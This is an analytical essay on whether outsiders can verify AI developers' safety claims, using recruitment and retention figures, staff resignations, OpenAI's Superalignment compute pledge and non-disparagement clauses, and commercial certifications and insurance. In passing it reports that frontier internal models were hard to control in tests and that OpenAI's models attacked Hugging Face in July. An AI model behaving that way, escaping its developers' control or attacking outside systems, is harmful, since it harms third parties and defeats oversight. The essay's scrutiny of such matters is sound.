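Amodei names neither the rivals nor the practices in this account, so outsiders cannot check it. His new recruits' accounts of their own motives are also unreliable, because they know what their future chief executive would like them to say, and because praising Anthropic's safety work is a more graceful way to decline a rival's job than saying Anthropic offered more money. A rival can partly correct for this if it knows what Anthropic offered. A candidate's stated reason is good evidence of their motives if they turned down more money to join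 Anthropic, but very little evidence if they took the higher offer. The message to the rival also promotes Anthropic at no cost to the company.

If competition for researchers pushes Anthropic's rivals to improve their safety practices, Anthropic will eventually lose its own hiring advantage. Candidates have less reason to prefer Anthropic once its rivals have similar practices, or appear to. A narrowing gap in recruitment therefore would not show whether the rivals had become safer.

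### Who stays and who moves

The gap did not seem to be narrowing in 2025. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) tracks the careers of more than 650 million professionals, largely through LinkedIn and similar profiles. It measured how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still with the company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic had kept 80% of them, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For moves between DeepMind and Anthropic, Fortune (2025) reported a ratio of almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

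Zeki's figures, which Nolan reported in August 2026, measure something else: how many researchers and engineers a company hires for each one who leaves.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Nolan) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

The DeepMind figure in the last column is for the third quarter of 2026, and the others are for 2025. DeepMind ranks second on one measure and last on the other, partly because its position got worse. In the second quarter of 2023, it hired about 12 people for each one who left.

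Anthropic comes first on both measures, but its lead over DeepMind in retention is too small to mean much. If SignalFire's Anthropic group had 200 people, chance could easily move the result by three percentage points. DeepMind was not founded as a safety-minded alternative to its rivals, yet it kept almost as large a share of its recruits, so safety is not the only thing that keeps researchers at a company.

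Growth accounts for much of the difference in the last column. If a company's headcount grows by a share *g* in a year and a share *a* of its original staff leave, it hires 1 + *g*/*a* people for each departure. Zeki put average yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic, 97% for OpenAI and 27% for DeepMind. If all three lost 10% of their staff a year, they would hire about 16, 11 and 4 people per departure, respectively. Applying the formula to the actual ratios of 22 for Anthropic and 5.7 for OpenAI implies that about 7% and 21% of their researchers, respectively, left in a year. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, but they suggest that Anthropic retains people unusually well.

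A company's age also affects its retention, because recent recruits have had less time to become bored or fall out with a manager. SignalFire expected some of the movement towards Anthropic, which it called "the hot new startup", and described DeepMind's older and larger staff as ripe for a move, but it still found the size of the shift striking. Company size can also distort a count of moves. If one company employs four times as many engineers as another, and engineers at both are equally likely to switch, four will move to the smaller company for each one who moves to the larger. Another SignalFire report, published in August 2025 and covered in Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), ranked Meta best among the big technology companies. Semafor noted that the short histories and small staffs of Anthropic and OpenAI made their retention hard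 to assess.

People mostly cite money and work as their reasons for leaving DeepMind. Three current and two former employees told Nolan about cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish, and in 2025 the Financial Times reported a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers. The biologists Stern studied would have wanted more pay to accept such limits. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, but 21% went to Meta, which was recruiting with cash. People also follow their colleagues. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers joined him soon afterwards.

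The timing of researchers' moves to Anthropic fits poorly with the idea that they moved mainly for safety. Anthropic already had its reputation for safety in 2023, when DeepMind was still hiring 12 people for each one it lost. Since then Anthropic has weakened its pledge to pause, while its products and the value of its shares have done extremely well. If safety were the main motive, more researchers would probably have moved earlier. However, more researchers may worry about AI now that the models are more capable, so the same reputation could attract more of them. Some researchers have resigned publicly over safety, which shows that the motive is real for them, but the migration data cannot show how many others share it.

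### Mission and money after the listing

In the summer of 2025 Meta was offering enormous pay packages to researchers at rival companies. Amodei refused to match them, saying this would be unfair to equally talented staff whom Meta had not approached, and OODA Loop reported him as saying that employees were staying anyway. Their turning down so much money suggests that they cared about something else, but they also owned shares or options in a company whose value was rising fast, and would probably have had to give up some of those by leaving early.

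Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026 made the size of those holdings public. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, and other awards covering over 1.1 billion shares. At the listing price of $83, each option was worth about $80. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the total at $232 billion for 5,300 employees, or about $44 million each. That average is misleading because a few hundred early employees hold over $100 million each. One estimate in Cameron's article puts up to 2,800 employees above $10 million, which suggests a typical stake is closer to $10 million than $44 million.

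With gains this large, accepting lower pay can look like a sacrifice or an investment. Suppose a researcher turned down $1 million a year in cash for $500,000 a year at Anthropic and options on 100,000 shares at $2.91. Over four years the researcher gave up $2 million in pay, and at the listing the options were worth $8 million. A researcher who had expected a 25% chance of that outcome, and worthless options otherwise, could have taken the job for the money alone. One who had put the chance at 5% would have valued the options at $400,000, and must have had other reasons to give up the remaining $1.6 million. Those might have been safety, the colleagues or the research. An outsider can't tell these cases apart from the choice alone, and the researcher may not remember the odds accurately after becoming rich.

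The earliest recruits had the least reason to expect such a gain, so they are the best evidence that Anthropic's mission attracts people. Those who joined in 2025 or 2026 are much weaker evidence.

Modest pay can also screen out candidates who do not share an organisation's aims, because they can earn more elsewhere. Anthropic has lost most of whatever screening it got this way. Fore reports that the company has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money. But a candidate who wants only the money now has a strong reason to profess concern about safety at the interview, and the interviewer will find this as hard to check as candidates find the company's own claims.

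Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. Departures after that will be hard to interpret, since some people will leave because they can afford to retire and others will stay for shares they cannot yet sell. Offers to new recruits may be more informative. Listed shares have a market price, so candidates can compare them with a rival's cash much more easily than they could compare a private start-up's options. That should make it easier to see whether researchers still accept less from Anthropic than from its competitors.

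## What employees can see and enforce once they are hired

A researcher who joins a company because of its reputation for safety can start checking that reputation in the first week. Employees can see whether the safety team gets the computing power it asks for, whether a bad test result ever delays a launch, and what kind of work earns a promotion, so they are the people most likely to notice if the company is pretending.

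A company that only pretends to care about safety loses nothing, however, until somebody acts on what they have noticed. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond to an organisation that is letting them down. They can leave, which deprives an AI developer of skills that are hard to replace, or they can complain, to managers or in public. Hirschman noted that leaving can weaken complaint, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers are worried about safety and half of those 30 resign. If nobody replaces them, the worried share falls from 30% to about 18%, and managers will hear fewer complaints.

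### Shares, secrets and loyalty

Employees earn their shares gradually, and anyone who leaves early loses those that have not yet vested. Suppose an employee has $3 million in unvested shares, expects to lose the job for speaking out, and sees a 10% chance that it would change anything. The change would have to be worth $30 million to that employee to justify speaking out. If ten such employees spoke out together and had a 60% chance of success, it would have to be worth only $5 million to each, but one of them would first have to approach the other nine. Vested shares also discourage criticism, because a scandal can lower their price.

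Confidentiality terms make it risky for employees to show outsiders any evidence. In early October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three employees who it said had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). All three worked on safety and had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was, so outsiders could not tell whether the three had given away trade secrets or something the public ought to know. Any company needs rules against leaks, but remaining staff may conclude that talking to a safety group could end their careers at OpenAI.

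Developers also limit who can read about unreleased models, because rivals and foreign governments would like to steal them. A tester who knows that a model failed a test may not know what executives decided afterwards, and an engineer who sees the model launch may never hear about the failure. Both can reasonably assume that somebody else has dealt with any problem.

Loyalty can stop employees from judging their own company accurately. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes how this happened at Anthropic, where Zarkesh worked from October 2024 until about August 2026 and led a research infrastructure team. Staff who believe their company is more responsible than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. They also have a reason to think badly of the rivals, because their own work is harder to defend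 if the rivals are careful too. Zarkesh saw the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving. This weakens the case for relying on employees to detect pretence, since the most committed may be the easiest to persuade that a particular retreat on safety was necessary.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The announcement also advertised jobs, urging successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch to it. The promised computing power was a strong inducement, because experiments on large models need many scarce chips, which few employers could offer.

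The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 was a fixed amount and the company's supply was growing quickly. If OpenAI had 100 units that summer and doubled its supply every year (invented numbers), the team's 20 units would be 20% of the total at first and 2.5% three years later.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Fortune also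 reported that OpenAI had not made clear how it would calculate the 20%.

OpenAI could have answered that fewer than eleven months of the four years had passed, but it could no longer keep the promise as made once it had dissolved the team. Its leaders may well have meant what they said in 2023. Serving ChatGPT's users took a lot of chips, and in November of that year Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, which probably hurt his team's requests. Whatever the reason, researchers who had joined for the computing power did not get it. They probably noticed the shortage well before the public heard of it in May 2024, and until then OpenAI could keep using the announcement to recruit.

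### What departing staff could say

In the same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and not to reveal that they had made it. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares. This was one reason outsiders heard so little from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

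OpenAI released former employees from these terms within a week of the Vox report. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. That last point is only limited reassurance, because a company has no need to carry out a threat that keeps everyone quiet. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024, when the company said it was removing the clauses and would not enforce them against former staff.

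While such terms were in force, outsiders could learn almost nothing from a quiet departure. If ten people left a company because they were worried and nine of them signed, the public would hear one complaint and might attribute it to a personal grudge.

### The resignations of 2026

The people who resigned in 2026 spoke more freely. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), left Anthropic after four months. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his posts had 169 million views five days later, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had drawn.

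Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares there would have vested, as he told Axios in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), though he kept his shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he expected it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He was therefore calling the race itself irresponsible. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also stresses that Coxon never called the safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it. Coxon's account is only slight evidence against the idea that Anthropic was pretending, since he had been there for four months and worked on building models rather than on safeguards.

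Anthropic made no visible attempt to suppress the argument. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He wrote that the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Such candour would be surprising from a company that wanted only to look safe, but it also makes public criticism less effective, because it is difficult to embarrass a company that agrees with its critic and carries on.

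David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, so he knew the documents outsiders rely on. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. In a passage that Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) includes, he called his colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices. But he said the sprint from one launch to the next left them too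 little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Almost any company that had made some improvement could say the same, and the reply does not address the pace of launches.

Zarkesh's letter of 26 November contains more that an outsider can check. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh also points to the company's abandoned pledge to pause. Yet Zarkesh believes that Anthropic was founded sincerely and still selects for altruistic people. If that is right, a company can move far from its original position even when almost no one in it is pretending.

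Some resignation letters give outsiders much less evidence. *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns* reprints a passage in which the team's head wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Without an example of what was set aside, a reader cannot tell whether the letter refers to a broken safeguard or to the ordinary frustrations of working in a large company.

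On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many current employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. "Many" is vague, and the doubts concern models that neither company had released, so the report does not prove that either had misled anyone. It does show why employees matter more as the gap between internal and public models widens. Customers cannot test a model that a company keeps internal, and unless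 the company admits outside assessors, only its own staff can judge the danger.

### What the departures changed

The clearest success was OpenAI's withdrawal of its non-disparagement terms in 2024. Former employees and journalists had documents, the clause was indefensible once people could read it, and OpenAI gave up very little by dropping it. Keeping it would probably have done the company more harm, since every candidate would have asked about it. Losing Sutskever and Leike hurt OpenAI far more, but it did not restore computing power to the team they had led, which OpenAI disbanded.

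Changes caused by the 2026 resignations are harder to find. OpenAI slowed its frontier work before either Coxon or Robinson resigned, and *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) discussed the decision on 19 August. OpenAI announced places for outside assessors in November, after Robinson left, but its models' attack on Hugging Face in July had already given it sufficient reason to do so. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with embedding external evaluators, delaying its next large pretraining run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. These measures are expensive, but Zarkesh's letter cannot have caused them, since it praises them. Coxon's resignation might have hastened some of them. No public evidence shows whether it did, and companies have little reason to credit a critic who has resigned. The work Coxon most objected to continued, and on 19 November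 he joined protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters to call for a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI.

Leaving can also have unintended effects. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the founders did so mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Their departure gave worried researchers somewhere else to work, but it also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, and Zarkesh now thinks Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race.

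### Whether to join

People who disagree about what insiders can achieve give opposite advice to those who care about safety. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and he thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He did not argue that Anthropic was safe, but he expected to do more good inside than outside, in a job that directly concerns how a very capable model behaves.

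People who reason this way take the company's existence as given and consider what one more worried employee would change. That employee may do safety research that needs access to the best models, or persuade the colleagues who build those models to take the risks seriously. If the company does something reckless, somebody has to be there to see it and report it, with whatever protection the law gives whistleblowers.

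Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave the opposite advice on 8 October 2026 in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is strongest where safety staff can write reports but cannot delay anything. It is also stronger if working at a company changes what people believe, as Zarkesh's experience suggests it can. A newcomer who plans to stay only while the company behaves well may gradually lower their standard for good behavior.

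Money adds to that pressure, even for employees who plan to give most of it away. In a LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one commenter said they had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity and intended to donate most of the rest, though they had not yet been able to sell any. Such an employee gains little personally from a high share price, but may still be reluctant to do anything that lowers it because the charities they support would gain a great deal from it.

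Well-known safety researchers also lend a company credibility by working there, because job candidates and legislators may assume that such people would not work for a careless company. But a worried researcher who follows Carlsmith's reasoning might join a careful company because its work is good, or a careless one because it needs more help, so the hire does not show which kind of company it is. The company benefits as soon as it announces the hire, even if it then ignores all of the researcher's advice. Carlsmith's public warning about his own employer partly corrects the impression, but only for people who read it.

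Outsiders can refuse to lend that credibility. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Employees could also make their decision to stay more informative by announcing, when they join, what would make them resign. If a respected researcher had promised to resign if the company stopped admitting outside testers, their staying would be some evidence that the testing continued. That evidence would weaken as the researcher's unvested shares grew in value, because resigning would cost them more.

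## What corporate customers buy when they buy trustworthy AI

Corporate customers can take their money elsewhere, whereas few employees control any of a developer's money. But customers see little beyond the product, so they know less than employees do about how the developer makes decisions about safety.

Suppose a bank wants an AI system to answer its customers' emails. Its security team first sends each vendor a questionnaire asking, for example, who can read the bank's data and whether the vendor will train models on it. The team also asks for certificates and audit reports. Pierce (2026), in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, writes that the report most online software companies get asked for during a sale is the SOC 2 report. Pierce's firm sells such audits, but AI developers make similar demands of their own suppliers. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, suppliers that handle the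 company's data must undergo independent security audits and hold recognised certifications. The bank's lawyers then negotiate who pays if the system leaks data or gives harmful advice. A few branches pilot the system, and after a year the bank decides whether to renew.

The pilot and the renewal are the only stages at which the bank relies on its own experience. If the pilot covers 1,000 emails and the system gets 1% of them wrong, the bank will see about ten mistakes. A fault that occurs once in a million emails has a 0.1% chance of appearing in the pilot. By the renewal, after a million emails, the chance is 63%, but the bank will learn of the fault only if somebody recognises it.

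A vendor that claims to be reliable but isn't will therefore probably lose the contract within a year or two. The chance of catching such a vendor, p in the earlier formula, is close to 1 for outages and common errors, but nothing in this purchase raises it much above zero for precautions against a catastrophe.

### Qualities that use does not reveal

Economists call something a credence good if buyers may be unable to judge its quality even after using it, unlike a shirt, which they can judge before buying, or a wine, which they can judge after drinking it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two meanings of the term. Some economists use it for repairs and medical treatment, where customers can tell whether the problem has gone away but not whether they needed such an expensive remedy. Others use it for goods such as organic food or dolphin-safe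 tuna, where customers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it.

Corporate customers cannot tell from using a model whether its developer took precautions against catastrophe, just as shoppers cannot tell from eating tuna whether it was caught without harming dolphins. A bank that uses a model to answer email will get the same replies whether or not the developer checked that the model refuses to help with biological weapons. Data security is only slightly easier to judge, since a careless vendor may go for years without a leak, or without anyone noticing one.

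If buyers cannot tell careful vendors from careless ones, they will pay both the same, and the careful vendors cannot recover the cost of their care. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 as a "market for lemons", after the American slang for bad used cars. One solution is a third-party certificate. An assessor inspects what customers cannot see, and every customer can use the result.

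### What the certificates examine

| Assurance | What the assessor examines | Who chooses the scope | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over security and, if the vendor wishes, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | The vendor | The vendor |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's system for managing AI | The organisation | The organisation |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nothing, since it is guidance with no certificate | The user | Nobody, unless the user hires a reviewer |
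| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's safeguards, including tests of its behaviour | The vendor | The vendor |

A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on a vendor's controls, such as its rules on who may open customers' files. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, writes the criteria. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains that the vendor's managers describe their system and assert in writing that its controls were good enough to meet the company's own commitments to customers. The auditor then tests the controls and gives an opinion on that assertion. A "Type 2" report covers both the design of the controls and how well they worked over a period.

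The vendor decides much of what the auditor examines. KPMG's *SOC2* (2025) advises companies to list the services they want evaluated and choose the criteria. Baker Tilly, another accounting firm, notes that only the security criteria are compulsory. A vendor whose chatbot gives customers bad financial advice can therefore still truthfully show them a clean security report.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It defines a management system as a set of policies, objectives and processes for achieving those objectives. The standard, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), covers risk assessments, internal audits and reviews by senior managers. Each organisation sets its own AI objectives.

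A certificate under this standard therefore shows that a company follows a process, not how its models behave. Two developers might both test every model for help with weapons, record the results and review them each quarter. If one refused to release a model that gave useful help in 1% of attempts and the other tolerated 30%, both could in principle hold the certificate. The certificate has some value, because a company with no process would probably fail to get it, and a company that assesses its risks is more likely to notice them.

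Anthropic holds this certificate, and its *Transparency Hub* presents it as independent validation of the company's "risk frameworks". That is fair if "risk frameworks" means the management system. But the same part of the page opens with the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, so a customer could easily conclude that an outside assessor had endorsed the danger thresholds in that policy. Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses hold the certificate too, so it hardly helps a customer choose among large suppliers.

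NIST, the American government's standards agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the framework offers no direct path to certification. A vendor's claim to be "aligned with NIST" is therefore its own assessment, unless it has hired somebody to check.

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing what the bank wants to know. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025 for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says that certification involves thousands of simulated attacks based on real incidents, with new tests every quarter. The auditor gathers evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

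AIUC also wrote the standard, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certified vendors can buy. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, its staff help vendors fix the gaps they find, in a process that typically takes four to eight weeks. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents failed. The more they expect to pay in claims, the stronger that reason is. It is weakest for catastrophes, because an insurer pays only up to the policy limit and such events are too rare to show up in its yearly results.

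The standard's wording is also loosest on catastrophes. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists the standard's controls against severe harm to society, which call for vendors to "implement or document" guardrails. Zeltser warns that vendors can satisfy some of these requirements with paperwork alone. Vendors also choose which of their agents to submit, so a bank has to check that the certificate covers the agent, model version and data connections it will use.

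### When careless sellers want the seal more

A certificate is evidence that a vendor is careful only if careful vendors are more likely than careless ones to hold it. Suppose 80% of vendors are careful. If 90% of careful vendors and 60% of careless ones are certified, a certified vendor has an 86% chance of being careful. If 90% of both are certified, the chance stays at 80%. If careless vendors want the certificate more, and 90% of them hold it compared with 50% of careful ones, the chance falls to 69%, and a buyer should trust a certified vendor less than one picked at random.

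Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found a case of this among the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman served as an advisory board member. Its software visited hundreds of thousands of sites, entered a new email address in each form to count the resulting junk mail, and installed downloads on virtual computers to check for spyware.

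TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, since its income came from the sites it certified. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. Sites also paid its competitor BBBOnline, but BBBOnline set somewhat stricter requirements, and its seal had some positive value. A certificate can therefore be worth something even when the seller pays for it.

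Edelman also asked why users had not learned to ignore a misleading seal. One possible reason is that a certifier's first members are reputable, and users are slow to notice when worse companies join. An AI certificate first held by well-known companies could likewise keep customers' trust after worse companies obtain it.

A bank's security team should be harder to fool than a consumer. Instead of relying on a logo, the team can read a Type 2 SOC report, which describes the auditor's tests and their results. But auditors compete for repeat business, and Zeltser notes that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* carries a notice that the institute is looking into anonymous allegations, which may be false, about a compliance vendor it does not name.

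### Whether buyers pay for assurance

The spread of SOC 2 is the best evidence that corporate buyers care about assurance of some kind. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) recount in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that no law required it. Large customers began to require an independent report before buying, so suppliers had to get one. A vendor loses sales without a report but cannot charge extra for having one when every rival has one too.

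Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten ways of governing or assessing AI and rated the market signal from both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as "None". Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, scored "Strong". The ratings are their own judgements, and their paper argues for a new kind of certification. It appears under the name of the Digital Trust Council, where one of them works. They also observe, convincingly, that a developer that documents its models' weaknesses gives competitors and opposing lawyers a list of them. A vendor that admits to a problem in the bank's questionnaire may lose the contract to one that never looked for it.

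The same paper cites surveys by Bain and IBM to support the claim that firms that invest in responsible AI can adopt AI faster. Bain sells advice on AI and IBM sells software for governing it, so both gain if executives believe this. The link may also exist because well-run firms are better at both. Neither finding would show that a buyer chose one vendor over another because of its assurances.

Two independent studies from 2026 come closer to answering that question, but they tested individuals instead of companies. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market for lemons. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Some participants got no information about the systems' quality, while others saw each system's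 accuracy but not the quality of its data.

Participants who saw the accuracy scores avoided most of the bad systems, which improved their results enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems on offer. But they did not use AI more often. Even in a group that saw both measures, participants handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about 20% less than if they had handed over every decision. Assurance changed which product people chose and left total demand about the same, which would be enough to reward a vendor with good scores. However, the scores were true and participants had no reason to doubt them, so the experiment cannot show how buyers treat a claim that might be empty.

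*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay per month for AI agents to handle various parts of their lives. For each step up in trust in AI, the odds that someone would pay anything were about 1.5 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance of paying to about 60%. Among those willing to pay, trust was not significantly linked to the amount. The prices were hypothetical, and trust in AI generally is different from trust in one vendor. Still, the result matches the history of SOC 2, in which assurance gets a vendor considered but does not let it charge more.

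A developer can't use either study to estimate how many contracts it would win with a better safety record. A good test would show real purchasing managers offers that differ only in their assurances, some of which cost the vendor nothing. If the managers rewarded the free assurances just as much, vendors would have little reason to pay for the expensive ones.

### Who will put money behind the promise

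A vendor can also offer an indemnity, which is a contractual promise to cover certain losses. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced in late 2023 that they would defend business customers against some copyright claims over what their models produce. These promises are better evidence than a statement of principles, since the companies have to pay if they have misjudged the risk. But they are evidence only about copyright risk, and the same vendor may still refuse to pay for wrong answers.

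Dulleck and colleagues tested how much liability matters in an experiment with 936 people. Buyers needed either a cheap or an expensive service and did not know which. Sellers knew, and could save money by supplying the cheap one to a buyer who needed the expensive one. The market worked much better when the rules made sellers liable, meaning they had to supply a service good enough to solve the buyer's problem. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference. Competition lowered prices, but without liability sellers still frequently supplied too little.

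The result favours contract terms over reputation, but the experiment differed from the AI market in two ways. Its buyers knew only how a seller had treated them, whereas news of an AI company's failures reaches other customers too. Liability in the experiment also made it impossible for sellers to supply too little, while a contract only makes doing so more expensive. Vendors of business software commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees, so if the bank pays $500,000 a year and a leak costs it $4 million, the bank bears $3.5 million of the loss.

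The bank can find out whether a vendor is careful by asking for a higher liability limit. Suppose a careful vendor has a 1% chance of such a leak each year and a careless one 5%. Raising the limit from $500,000 to $4 million would cost the careful vendor an average of $35,000 a year and the careless one $175,000. If the bank offers $100,000 extra a year for the higher limit, only the careful vendor should accept. This offer meets Spence's condition, and it works without an auditor as long as vendors know how careful they are and can afford to pay for a leak.

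Insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three for ordinary business liability policies, which together remove cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals.

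It is harder to tell how many customers have lost cover. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force. A month later, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies did not mention AI, which leaves the insurer and the customer to argue over a claim once it arises. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies.

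Insurers can exclude AI without thinking it is especially dangerous, because they need past claims to set a price and AI has produced few. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, told Insurance Journal that without them insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all. The law firm Fenwick compares the change to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers first excluded hacking from ordinary policies and later sold separate cover for it.

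The standard exclusions don't help in judging developers because they treat all generative AI alike. The bank gets no better terms for choosing a careful vendor. An insurer that charged less for one developer's model than for another's would be risking its own money on that difference, and customers could learn more from the discount than from most certificates. Some firms are moving in this direction. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's founders compare their plans to the crash tests that car insurers developed. Car insurers could learn from a steady stream of crashes, but AI catastrophes will not provide that kind of evidence.

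### Private reliability and public risk

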